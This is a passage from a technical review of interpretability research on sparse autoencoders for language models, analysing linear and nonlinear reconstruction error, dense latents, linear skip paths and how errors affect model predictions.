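The latents themselves are the best evidence for this conclusion. The medical SAEs have latents for infectious mononucleosis, hair cells in the ear and fractures of the femur. O'Neill and colleagues' examples from a Gemma Scope SAE with 32,768 latents are mostly general, such as latents for the word "often" or the articles "a" and "an". These are selected examples, but they fit the idea that few of Gemma Scope's latents represent medical concepts.

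The lower R² is weaker evidence, because a smaller error alone lowers the minimum R². The fitted curve for Gemma Scope gives an explained variance of 0.75 at 131,072 latents, measured on the Pile. If the medical SAE explains 15% to 20% more, its FVU is between 0.05 and 0.14, depending on whether the increase is in percentage points or relative. Gemma Scope's R² is 0.51, about twice its FVU. The same ratio would give the medical SAE an R² of 0.10 to 0.28, even if its losses were spread over directions as unevenly as Gemma Scope's.

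Gemma Scope is also at a disadvantage because its developers trained it on other text. A latent's direction includes a little of whatever tends to occur with its feature in the training text. A latent for "chest", for example, might include some of "exercise" or "shirt". In exam questions, "chest" occurs with other features, so the latent adds the wrong ones to the reconstruction and the error correlates with the latent's activity. A linear map can predict part of this error even if Gemma Scope has a latent for every medical feature. Refitting only Gemma Scope's decoder to the medical text would add no latents, so it would show how much of the difference such mismatches could explain.

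O'Neill and colleagues do not describe a separate test set, so the medical SAEs may also benefit from being evaluated on their own training text. This benefit is probably small if they trained on the text only once.

They also report a higher nonlinear FVU for the medical SAEs. If these SAEs only learned features that Gemma Scope lacks, their linear error should be lower and their nonlinear error about the same. At 131,072 latents, the result is also hard to reconcile with the other figures. With an FVU of at most 0.14 and an R² at least as large, the nonlinear FVU can be at most 0.12, about the same as Gemma Scope's on the Pile. Gemma Scope's nonlinear FVU may be lower on medical text than on the Pile. Or O'Neill and colleagues may mean the nonlinear share of the error, since they describe the quantity as a fraction of "the residual" although their formula divides by the activation's variance.

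### Training a second SAE on the error

A more direct way to look for missing features is to train another SAE on the error. *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (2025) describes keeping a general SAE fixed and training a second one to reconstruct its error on text from a particular domain. Adding the two outputs gives the full reconstruction. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) extends the idea to a sequence of SAEs, each trained on the error left by the previous ones. In both papers, the later SAEs are meant to learn features that the earlier ones lack.

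That reasoning fails for the toy SAE. Its error is (0, 1.5) when both features are present and (0, −0.5) otherwise. A second SAE could reconstruct this error perfectly with a bias of (0, −0.5) and one latent that adds (0, 2) when both features are present. The new latent has the same direction as one of the first SAE's latents. It corrects introduced error, but one would have to compare the new latents with the old ones to distinguish it from a missing feature.

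The forum post *domain specific saes* describes an experiment with specialised SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2B, using textbooks from single subjects such as high-school biology. Compared with the features from an alternative method, the specialised SAE's features were rarer in web text and less similar to those of the general SAE. *Decoding Dark Matter*, by Muhamed, Diab and Smith, also uses specialised SAEs because general ones struggle to capture rare concepts. These results make it likely that general SAEs lack real features, but they do not show how much of the error the missing features cause.

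### How much of the error missing features can explain

Some features are almost certainly missing. O'Neill and colleagues cite an SAE with 34 million latents for Claude 3 Sonnet that had features for only about 60% of London's boroughs, though the model could list every borough and name streets in many of them.

However, features this rare add little to the error. The layer 20 SAE with 131,072 latents explains about 75% of the variance with 60 active latents per token, an average of 1.25% per latent. In the fitted curves, features that a wider SAE would learn make up 6.5% of the variance, equivalent to about five missing features of average strength on each token. If each were present on one token in a million, there would have to be about five million of them. That many features spread evenly over 3,584 dimensions would interfere with one another and with the learned features, and R² would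 be close to the FVU.

Gemma Scope's R² is about twice its FVU. Missing features from one subject might share directions in which the rest of the activation varies little. This would raise R², but the evidence for rare missing features does not show that they share such directions.

The effect of width roughly indicates how much of the linear error missing features could cause. If all the error that a wider dictionary removes is linear, the fitted curves imply that missing features account for about two thirds of the linear error at 16,384 latents, half at 131,072 and a third at about a million. These shares may be too high, because some of the extra latents in a wider SAE could correct introduced error or represent common combinations of features.

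The claim that the dictionary systematically misses features is most plausible for narrow SAEs and for text unlike their training text. For wide SAEs on familiar text, most of the linear error in the fit remains no matter how many latents are added. Features that a wider SAE would learn cannot explain this remaining error, but a dense component or predictable error introduced by the SAE could.

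## Dense, low-rank structure as the explanation

An activation may contain a component that is present on nearly every token but varies along only a few dozen directions. Position in the text is a plausible example, since every token has a position. To represent this component, an SAE must use some of its active latents on nearly every token. If the SAE leaves it out, the error contains the activation's projection onto a fixed subspace, which a linear map can predict from the activation even if the SAE misses no sparse features. This could explain the linearly predictable error that remains in wide SAEs.

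Engels and colleagues' model of the error has a different dense component, which they assume does not fit into a low-dimensional subspace. How well a sparse code can represent this component depends heavily on its number of dimensions.

### Why dense structure is expensive for a sparse code

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, prove a limit on how much of a dense component a TopK code can keep. They wanted to explain why latents that seem to represent reasoning often respond to cue words such as "wait". In their model, an activation is a cue of fixed strength along one direction plus normally distributed variation, with equal variance, along r other directions. All the directions are perpendicular, and the dictionary has exactly one latent for each. The code keeps the k coordinates with the largest absolute values.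 On average, the share of the dense component's variance that it keeps is at most

(k/r) · (2 ln(2r) + 2)

The k largest squared coordinates add up to at most k times the largest one, and the largest of r squared normal variables averages at most (2 ln(2r) + 2) times their variance. Dividing by the total variance gives the bound, which for fixed k shrinks towards zero as r grows, roughly as k(log r)/r.

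The bound is loose because it assumes every kept coordinate is as large as the largest one. The last column of the table gives the approximate share that the code actually keeps in this model if it uses all k latents for the dense component.

| Dimensions r | Active latents k | Upper bound | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 1 | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| 24 | 3 | none (above 1) | 0.48 |
| 24 | 12 | none (above 1) | 0.92 |
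| 1,000 | 60 | none (above 1) | 0.32 |
| 3,584 | 60 | 0.33 | 0.13 |

In this model, the error is zero in each coordinate the code keeps and equals the coordinate itself in each one it drops. The best linear prediction of the error therefore multiplies each coordinate by the share of variance lost, and its R² equals that share. With 3,584 dimensions and 60 active latents, R² is 0.87, even though the dictionary contains every direction.

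The theorem supports the explanation only for components with many more dimensions than the SAE has active latents. For a component with 24 dimensions, the bound is vacuous once k reaches 3, and 12 active latents are enough to keep most of the variance. An SAE with an L0 of 60 can devote 12 latents to the component if its variance is large enough to justify using them.

An SAE also has far more latents than dimensions, so it could in principle beat the bound by having a latent close to every direction in the subspace. But this quickly becomes impractical as the subspace's dimension grows. In 24 dimensions, it would take at least two billion latents to have one within about 26 degrees (a cosine of 0.9) of every direction.

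An L1 penalty, which reduces each coordinate by a fixed amount and sets small ones to zero, gives similar results. In Ma and colleagues' version of the loss with a penalty of 0.5, a cue of strength 1 keeps 56% of its squared length. A dense component with the same average squared length keeps 9% if it has 24 dimensions and 0.2% if it has 100. Spreading the same variance over more directions makes each coordinate smaller, so more of them are set to zero.

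### Latents that are active on many tokens

Trained SAEs do encode some dense structure. Gao and colleagues noticed in 2024 that an SAE could learn the k directions with the most variance, and that this strategy would become competitive as k approaches d. Their SAEs for GPT-2 small, which has 768 dimensions, began to have many dense latents around k = 256 and had more at k = 512. At k = 512, the reconstruction error also depended much less on width.

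Dense latents also occur at much lower L0. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) studies latents that are active on more than 10% of tokens, mainly in Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. Judging by the proportions it reports, the last-layer SAE with 16,384 latents has roughly 105 of them. That is under 1% of the dictionary, but on average at least ten of them are active on each token.

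Most dense latents come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. Sun and colleagues compared each latent with every other latent, multiplying the cosine similarity of their encoder weights by that of their decoder directions, and took the highest product as the latent's score. The score is close to 1 if the two latents' encoder weights are nearly opposite and their decoder directions are too. Most latents active on more than 30% of tokens score above 0.9. The pattern also appears in TopK SAEs and in GPT-2.

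A pair of opposite latents represents a line. Activations in these SAEs cannot be negative, so one latent covers positive positions along the line and the other covers negative ones. Dorrell shows that for data that vary along a single direction, the best nonnegative sparse code uses one latent if the variable is sparse and two opposite latents if it is dense. A dense line therefore uses two dictionary entries and at most one active latent on each token.

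Sun and colleagues tested whether dense latents are an artefact of training. They trained TopK SAEs on the last layer of Gemma 2 2B, removed the subspace spanned by the dense latents from the activations, and trained new SAEs on what was left. The new SAEs learned almost no dense latents. Removing the subspace of an equal number of ordinary latents did not have this effect. They repeated the experiment at two widths, 16,384 and 32,768 latents. Longer training did not reduce the number of dense latents.

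The experiment shows that dense latents come from particular directions in the activation, but the language model's own features in those directions could still be sparse. Many sparse features that share a small subspace could produce the same result, and Sun and colleagues suspect that some dense latents are noisy mixtures of sparse features.

They identified six kinds of information in dense latents:

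| Kind | What the latents track |
|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text |
| Context-binding | The current topic, which differs from text to text |
| Nullspace | Directions with little direct effect on the next token, some of which affect how certain the prediction is |
| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token |
| Meaningful words | Whether the token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb |
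| Principal component | The direction in which activations vary most |

Position is the clearest case of information the model needs on every token. The context-binding latents are more surprising because they seem to have no fixed meaning. When Sun and colleagues pushed activations towards one latent of such a pair, the model's continuation often moved to the topic the latent had marked earlier in the same text. A language model classified 2% to 5% of these continuations as unclear when given examples of the latent's activity from the same text, and 53% to 80% when the examples came from other texts.

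The six kinds cover fewer than half of the dense latents. Even a complete list would provide little information about the error, because dense latents represent structure that the SAE learned, and whatever they reconstruct accurately is absent from the error.

### A linear path beside the SAE

Dense structure would not need any latents if the SAE had another way to represent it. Deng and colleagues add a small linear path, which gives a reconstruction of the form

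x̂ = Dz + UVx + b

V is an r × d matrix that maps the activation to r numbers, and U is a d × r matrix that maps them back to d dimensions. The rank r must be small, because an unrestricted path could copy the whole activation and leave the SAE nothing to reconstruct. For Gemma 2 2B, where d = 2,304, a path with r = 24 has about 111,000 weights, compared with 5.3 million in b*, the best linear map from activation to error.

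If U and the decoder minimise the squared error, the error is uncorrelated with both Vx and the latents' activities. It is then uncorrelated with the whole reconstruction, so the identity Cov(e, x) = Cov(e) still holds, and

V · Cov(e) = Cov(Vx, e) = 0

A well-trained path perfectly reconstructs the r directions that V projects onto, on every token and without using any active latents, so the error has no variance along those directions.

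This removes any error that the SAE made along those directions, and it frees the latents that represented them, which can reduce the error elsewhere. In the toy case with one active latent per token, the SAE reconstructs the first coordinate perfectly, and all of the error is in the second. A rank-1 path that carries the first coordinate still removes both the linear error of 0.10 and the nonlinear error of 0.05, because the SAE can now use its one active latent for the second coordinate.

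Deng and colleagues trained BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs with such a path on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. A path of rank 24 reduced the number of dense latents by up to 84%. At the same L0, the remaining latents also did better on sparse probing, a test of how well a few latents can identify a property of the text.

The path mostly absorbed the top principal components and a few coordinates with unusually large values. This is somewhat hard to reconcile with Sun and colleagues' finding that dense latents, apart from one pair aligned with the first principal component, lie mostly outside the span of the top five. Perhaps most of the dense latents represent lower-ranked components among the 24.

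The language model depends heavily on what the path absorbs. Removing it from the activations raised the cross-entropy (the model's average prediction loss) 7.5-fold. Removing the top 24 principal components, which span nearly the same subspace, raised it only 2.8-fold, so the directions that matter to the model's predictions are evidently not quite the same as those with the most variance. But removing a large part of every activation also gives later layers inputs unlike any in training, so the 7.5-fold increase is not due only to lost information.

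Another experiment by Deng and colleagues suggests that ordinary SAEs do represent this component. When they removed the 787 sparse latents most closely aligned with it, the cross-entropy rose only 2.9-fold. They conclude that sparse dictionaries encode the component redundantly across many latents. If so, SAEs represent it inefficiently rather than leaving it in the error.

### What happens to the error

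*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* measures how a rank-1 linear path, the simplest case, affects the error. The SAE trains on activations without their first principal component, which is added back to the reconstruction afterwards. At the same L0, the error outside this component fell by 33.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B and by 0.8% to 4.9% in the other models tested.

The path must have achieved this because removing the first principal component helped the SAE reconstruct everything else, as in the toy case. The standard SAEs already captured that component, since error along it made up less than 0.3% of their total error. Each of them used between 38 and 106 latents to represent it jointly, and those latents also pointed partly in other directions, where their contributions had to cancel.

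Using fewer latents for the strongest direction does not always help an SAE reconstruct the remaining variance. When one latent in a GPT-2 SAE was initialized along the first principal component, the median number of latents sharing that direction fell from 65 to one, but the unexplained fraction of the remaining variance rose from 0.149 to 0.165.

Related evidence comes from transcoders, which predict the output of one component of a language model from its input, using sparse latents like those of an SAE. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, add a linear path from input to output, called a skip connection:

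ŷ = Dz + Sx + b

Here ŷ is the predicted output and S is a matrix of unrestricted rank. Leaving the rank unrestricted does not make the task trivial, because the true output is a nonlinear function of the input. The skip connection lowered the reconstruction loss. This is only indirect evidence, because a transcoder's linear path captures the linear part of a computation, whereas Deng and colleagues' path captures part of the activation itself.

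### How much linear error dense structure could explain

The dense structure that researchers have identified mostly has high variance, and SAEs reconstruct it well. The linearly predictable error comes mainly from directions in which the SAE captures little of the variance. Dense structure can explain this error directly only if there are other dense directions that the SAE fails to reconstruct because they would reduce the error too little to justify an active latent.

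The sizes involved make this explanation at least plausible. In the curves fitted to layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, linear error equal to 6.4% of the activation's variance remains however wide the SAE is. If this error came from 24 directions that the SAE didn't reconstruct at all, each would account for about 0.27% of the variance on average. An active latent in the SAE with 131,072 latents explains 1.25% on average, so using one for such a direction on every token would be a poor use of it.

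However, Deng and colleagues' path could have carried the directions that the SAE had ignored, and it absorbed the top principal components instead. Since training favors whatever reduces the error most, freeing latents probably reduced it more than filling in 24 ignored directions would have. This suggests that the linear error is spread over many more than 24 directions, at least in that layer. The evidence is not conclusive, because an ignored direction could also be a top component and training may not find the best path.

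*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* also gives evidence that activations are not mainly low-rank. With 64 active latents, its SAEs explain more of the variance outside the first principal component than 64 principal components do, but still leave 12% to 33% of it unexplained. A dense component of a few dozen dimensions can be important to the model and still account for a minority of this variance.

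No published work seems to compare the R² of the error before and after adding a linear path. The accounts predict different results for a path of rank 24:

- If the SAE ignores a dense subspace of at most 24 dimensions, the path should remove most of the linear error and leave the nonlinear error about the same.
- If dense structure mainly uses up active latents, both parts should shrink, much as they do when L0 rises. Lowering L0 by the number of latents that the path frees should then undo most of the improvement.
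- If the linear error comes from missing features in thousands of directions, the path should change it very little, while a wider dictionary should reduce it.

A fall in R² alone would not establish whether dense, low-rank structure explains the linearly predictable error, since a smaller error also has a lower minimum R². Researchers would need to report the linear and nonlinear errors separately, as fractions of the activation's variance, and repeat the measurement at several ranks.

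A path of rank 24 would also fail to remove a dense component with hundreds of dimensions, so such a component would look like missing features. One way to distinguish the two is to train a sparse dictionary on the linear error, which should find clear features only if the error contains them. Engels and colleagues did this for an SAE with about 16,000 latents at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. The SAE trained on the linear error reconstructed its target better and had more interpretable latents than one trained on the nonlinear error. Some of the linear error in this fairly narrow SAE therefore probably consists of sparse features, but the comparison does not show how much. The same experiment on a million-latent SAE would be more informative, because that SAE should miss fewer features and any dense component should make up more of its linear error.

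## The part of the error that cannot be predicted linearly

Engels and colleagues think the linear error is mostly missing features and the dense component, and the nonlinear error is mostly introduced error. If they are right, the two parts should behave differently, so they compared how predictable the size of each part is, how well a new SAE can reconstruct it, and how much the language model's predictions improve when they add it back.

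### The size of each part

Engels and colleagues reused the error-norm probe, which predicts a vector's squared length from the activation and does well when the vector is a sum of sparse, nearly perpendicular features. They applied it to the activation, the reconstruction, the error, and the error's linear and nonlinear parts, for 329 SAEs from Gemma Scope and Llama Scope. The probe predicted the squared length of the linear error notably better than that of the nonlinear error or the whole error. They take this as a sign that the nonlinear error is not a sparse sum of linear features.

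However, an SAE with no missing features can produce the same ordering. Take the toy SAE that can use only one of its two latents per token, but let each feature be present on a smaller share p of tokens. Write z₁ and z₂ for the features' presence (1 if present, 0 if not). The SAE drops the second feature, which has strength 2, whenever both are present, and its bias makes up for the average loss. The second coordinate of the error is then 2z₁z₂ − 2p², and the best linear map splits it into

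linear error = 2p(z₁ + z₂ − 2p)

nonlinear error = 2(z₁ − p)(z₂ − p)

The table gives the R² of the norm probe for each:

| Tokens with each feature | Whole error | Linear error | Nonlinear error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.18 | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| 1% | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

All of this error, including the linear part, is introduced error. The linear error scores well because it inherits its sparsity from the activation. If an activation is a sum of sparse features, multiplying it by b* gives a sum of the same features at the same strengths but in different directions. The toy SAE is unrealistic, since the norms of real SAE errors are far more predictable than 0.18. But one would expect sparse activations to give the linear error a higher score wherever the error comes from.

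### Training new SAEs on each part

The earlier comparison of new SAEs, in which the one trained on linear error did better, used the errors of a single layer 20 SAE with about 16,000 latents. Engels and colleagues chose it because its linear and nonlinear errors are about the same size. After about 100 million tokens of training, the new SAEs had these FVUs:

| Target | FVU | Share of variance explained |
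|---|---|---|
| Linear error | 0.54 | 46% |
| Nonlinear error | 0.59 | 41% |

They then scored 1,000 random latents from each new SAE for interpretability. Llama 3.1 70B wrote an explanation of each latent from the texts that activated it most, then used only that explanation to predict whether the latent would be active on other texts. The latents trained on linear error scored about 5 percentage points higher, at every level of activity.

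Both differences are small. If the nonlinear error were mostly unstructured, they should be much larger. In the earlier calculation, 60 active latents kept only 13% of the variance of noise spread evenly over 3,584 dimensions. The new SAE explained 41% of the nonlinear error, so that error probably contains a good deal of sparse structure, although noise with uneven variance would also be easier to reconstruct than evenly spread noise. O'Neill and colleagues call the nonlinear remainder "harder-to-capture", but the difference here is only 5 percentage points.

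Some of the interpretable latents found in the linear error may duplicate latents the original SAE already has, rather than represent features it missed. This can happen with any second SAE trained on an error.

### Putting each part back

To measure how each part affects the language model, Engels and colleagues replaced the activation with the SAE's reconstruction plus either the linear or the nonlinear error. They used layer 20 SAEs of Gemma 2 9B with an L0 near 60 or a width of about 16,000. They scored each part by the share of the lost performance it recovered, where 0% is the model's loss with the reconstruction alone and 100% is the loss of the unmodified model. Each part recovered about as much as its size would suggest, and the linear error perhaps slightly more.

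Adding the linear error to the reconstruction leaves only the nonlinear error in the activation, and vice versa. The two parts have nearly the same effect in this test, so the model is about equally sensitive to both. The result shows that the nonlinear error is not a harmless by-product of the SAE, but it does not help to identify the source of that error, because a badly reconstructed feature can hurt the model as much as a missing one.

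The three tests are weaker evidence for two different kinds of error than Engels and colleagues suggest when they conclude that their split is "a meaningful one". The only differences with published figures are about 5 points, and the sparsity of the activation could account for the difference in the norm probe.

### Choosing latents more carefully

If the SAE itself introduces the nonlinear error, a better choice of latents might reduce it. An SAE's encoder computes every latent's activity in a single step, from one dot product per latent, so a latent can respond to features that merely overlap with its own. A slower algorithm can choose latents one at a time, accounting for those it has already chosen.

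Smith (2024), in *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team*, describes one such algorithm, called gradient pursuit. It keeps the SAE's dictionary and discards the encoder. All activities start at zero, and the residual r, the part of the activation not yet explained, starts as the whole activation (minus the decoder bias). Each round then has four steps:

1. Compute the dot product of r with every latent's direction, and add the latent with the largest one to the chosen set.
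2. Form a list g that contains these dot products for the chosen latents and zeros for all the others. Changing the activities in proportion to g reduces the squared error fastest.
3. Add λg to the activities, where λ = (r·c)/(c·c) and c = Dg. This step size gives the largest possible reduction in that direction.
4. Set any negative activity to zero and recompute r.

The number of rounds sets the number of active latents. A simpler algorithm, matching pursuit, sets each latent's activity when it chooses that latent and never revises the value. Gradient pursuit adjusts the activities of all the chosen latents in every round, which matters when their directions overlap. It isn't guaranteed to find the best set of latents, because doing so is computationally intractable in general.

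In a one-layer model, Smith found that this method preserved the model's predictions better than the SAE's own encoder at the same number of active latents. He also found that a dictionary trained with an L0 of 99 did better than sparser dictionaries, even when the method was limited to far fewer latents. The method and the encoder mostly agreed on strongly active latents but often disagreed on weakly active ones. It is unclear whether the latents the method chooses are closer to the features the model uses, because a language model cannot run an iterative search like this.

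Engels and colleagues ran gradient pursuit with the layer 20 dictionaries, allowing as many latents per token as the original SAE used. The total FVU fell by 3% to 5%, while the nonlinear FVU stayed almost constant. They suggest that the algorithm mainly corrects easy linear errors such as shrinkage. But O'Neill and colleagues found that rescaling Gemma Scope's reconstructions would barely improve them, so there may not be much overall shrinkage to correct.

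The contrast between the two figures may also be less informative than it looks. If the 3% to 5% reduction is relative, the FVU of the SAE with 131,072 latents would fall from 0.251 to about 0.24. An equal relative fall in the nonlinear FVU would take it from 0.122 to about 0.117, which would also be barely visible on a plot. If the reduction is in percentage points, however, it must have come mostly from the linear error.

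Bad choices by the encoder do not seem to cause most of the nonlinear error. In the toy SAE, gradient pursuit would choose the same latent as the encoder for the activation (4, 2) and leave the same error, because one latent is not enough to reconstruct the activation. More generally, a better choice of latents would not remove error caused by a limit on active latents, inaccurate directions in the dictionary, or missing features that a linear map cannot recover. Of these causes, the limit on active latents best fits the fact that nonlinear FVU falls as L0 rises.

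### Predicting the error from other SAEs

In Gemma 2, the activation at one layer is the activation at the previous layer plus the outputs of an attention block and a feed-forward block. Engels and colleagues predicted the error of the layer 20 SAE from the reconstructions of SAEs trained on these earlier components. The reconstructions predicted 4% to 14% of the variance of the nonlinear error and 6% to 10% of the variance of the total error.

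A linear function of an earlier SAE's reconstruction can predict part of the nonlinear error because that error is uncorrelated only with the layer 20 activation. The earlier reconstruction is a nonlinear function of the earlier activation, so it can contain information that no linear function of the layer 20 activation can extract. The amounts are modest. For the SAE with about 16,000 latents, even 14% of the nonlinear error is only about 2% of the activation's variance.

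The layer 20 SAE's own reconstruction did much better and predicted 50% of the nonlinear error. Engels and colleagues warn that this may be misleading because the nonlinear error is partly a function of the reconstruction. One can work out how large that effect is. Leaving out constants, the nonlinear error is e − b*x, and x = x̂ + e, so

nonlinear error = (I − b*)e − b*x̂

If the decoder is a least-squares fit, the error e is uncorrelated with the reconstruction x̂. The best linear prediction of the nonlinear error from x̂ is then exactly −b*x̂, which appears only because the nonlinear error is computed by subtracting b*x from e. A linear function of x̂ can therefore predict a large share of the nonlinear error even though it can't predict any of e.

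The toy SAE with the refitted decoder gives the same figure of 50%. Its error lies entirely in the second coordinate:

| Activation | Reconstruction | Error | Nonlinear error | Prediction from reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (4, 0) | (4, 1) | −1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| (0, 2) | (0, 2) | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| (4, 2) | (4, 1) | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

The prediction is perfect on the two activations that the SAE reconstructs perfectly, but useless on the two where the SAE fails. The table also shows that a token can have nonlinear error even when its total error is zero, because the linear map predicts an error that isn't there and the nonlinear error cancels it. A large nonlinear error on a token is therefore not enough to conclude that the SAE reconstructed it badly.

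The same effect could inflate the 4% to 14% from earlier components, because their reconstructions correlate with the layer 20 reconstruction. The 6% to 10% of the total error is more useful in practice, because researchers who trace how a model computes an answer could attribute that much of the error to interpretable latents.

*RESAE* (Poduval, Yeung and colleagues, 2026) uses the relation between layers before training instead of after it. It fits a linear map (plus a constant) from the activation at one layer to the activation at a later one, and trains the later SAE only on what the map does not predict. To reconstruct the later activation, it applies the map to the reconstruction of the earlier layer and adds the SAE's output. The SAE then does not have to use latents for information that the model merely carries forward.

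This method reconstructs less of the activation than ordinary SAEs do, but it raises the model's cross-entropy less when it replaces several layers at once. In Pythia-1.4B, it explained 78% to 86% of the variance, compared with 82% to 90% for ordinary SAEs. In Gemma 2 9B, replacing between four and seven layers in one pass raised the cross-entropy by 0.74 to 1.09, compared with 1.59 to 2.37 for ordinary SAEs. The advantage depends on enough latents being active, and in Pythia the ordinary SAEs did better at the lowest values of k.

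Poduval and colleagues do not separate linear from nonlinear error, so it is unknown whether their method reduces the nonlinear part. The method's total error is larger, so its benefit must come from which errors remain and how errors at different layers combine. Measuring linear or nonlinear FVU would not have shown this benefit.

### How damaging the errors are

An older result seemed to show that SAE errors are unusually harmful. In March 2024, Gurnee replaced activations in GPT-2 small with either their SAE reconstructions or random points at the same distance from the original activations. He measured how much the model's predictions changed using KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are the same and grows as they become more different. The reconstructions changed the predictions about 2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did. Claflin (2026), in *Feature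 Integration Spaces*, found a factor of about 3 for OpenLLaMA-3B.

The random points may have been too easy a comparison. Their directions were chosen uniformly from the whole space, whereas activations vary much more in some directions than in others. A random error therefore falls largely in directions that the model hardly uses. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, repeated the experiment with two better baselines: the difference between two random vectors with the same covariance as real activations, and the difference between two real activations from unrelated text.

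With these baselines, the random errors were generally about as damaging as the SAE's errors. The match was close at layer 6 but varied considerably between layers. Engels and colleagues say the effect disappears, which is slightly stronger than the results support. Lee and Heimersheim themselves write that questions remain about the differences between layers.

They also found a flaw in an earlier attempt at a better baseline, which moved each activation towards another one. Such a move partly subtracts the original activation, and that alone does more damage than adding something unrelated. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-2 is more sensitive to moves towards real activations than to moves in random directions, but some of that sensitivity may come from the subtraction.

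The size of an error is a poor guide to its effect. Lee and Heimersheim also tested end-to-end SAEs, which are trained to preserve the model's predictions instead of its activations. These SAEs generally make large errors that change the predictions very little.

Engels and colleagues put each part of the error back and compared the recovered loss with the size of that part, which assumes that equally large errors should do equal damage. If the linear and nonlinear errors lie in different directions, a fairer test would compare each with random errors that have the same covariance. An error that did more damage than its matched random errors would be a better candidate for something the model specifically uses.

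### Errors in a circuit for verb agreement

Average loss can hide how much a particular behaviour depends on the error. Researchers studying Gemma 2 2B in 2025 looked at sentences such as "The girls that the assistants hate", where the next verb must agree with "girls", not the nearer noun. They scored a part of the model 1 if it preferred the correct verb as strongly as the full model does, and 0 if it did no better than the model with all its internal activity set to average values.

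Replacing the SAE errors at the last token with their averages, in every layer except the last two, lowered the score to 0.13. Restoring the original values of about 25 latents per layer at layers 18 and 19, with the errors still ablated, raised it to roughly 0.8. The errors in earlier layers seem to matter largely because the model depends on them to compute these later features.

It might need the errors for at least two reasons. The errors could contain information about the sentence that the SAEs miss, such as intermediate steps in computing whether the subject is plural. Or the reconstructions without their errors could be so unlike normal activations that later layers process them badly. Commenters on the study suggested separating the linear from the nonlinear error. They argued that the second explanation would be more likely if only the nonlinear part mattered, whereas an effect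 of the linear part would suggest that there were features the SAEs had not learned.

No published work seems to have run this experiment. Claflin's work comes closest, since it splits an SAE's error into two parts and measures how each affects the model's predictions. Claflin predicted the error from the SAE's latents, using one term linear in their activities and one containing products of pairs of activities. Together, the two terms reduced the reconstruction error by 23% and the KL divergence by 30%. The linear term alone achieved almost all of this reduction in KL divergence, and the pairwise term alone less than 1%.

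These figures do not answer the commenters' question, because "linear" here means linear in the latents' activities, which are already nonlinear functions of the activation. A term of this kind cannot reduce the error of an SAE with a least-squares decoder, since that error is uncorrelated with every latent. The linear term probably helped here because Claflin restricted the SAE to its 250 most active latents for this comparison, so the decoder no longer fitted the activities it received. The term would then mostly have refitted the decoder.

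Ablating the linear and nonlinear errors separately in the verb circuit would be easy, but the result would be hard to interpret in the way the commenters proposed. The toy SAE shows that linear error can come from features the SAE has learned, and that missing features in superposition can leave mostly nonlinear error. Swapping errors between sentences would be more informative. The researchers had already found that errors taken from a sentence with the other grammatical number push the model towards the other verb form, so the errors contain information about the subject. Repeating the swap with only the linear or only the nonlinear error would show which part of the error contains that information, whatever its origin.
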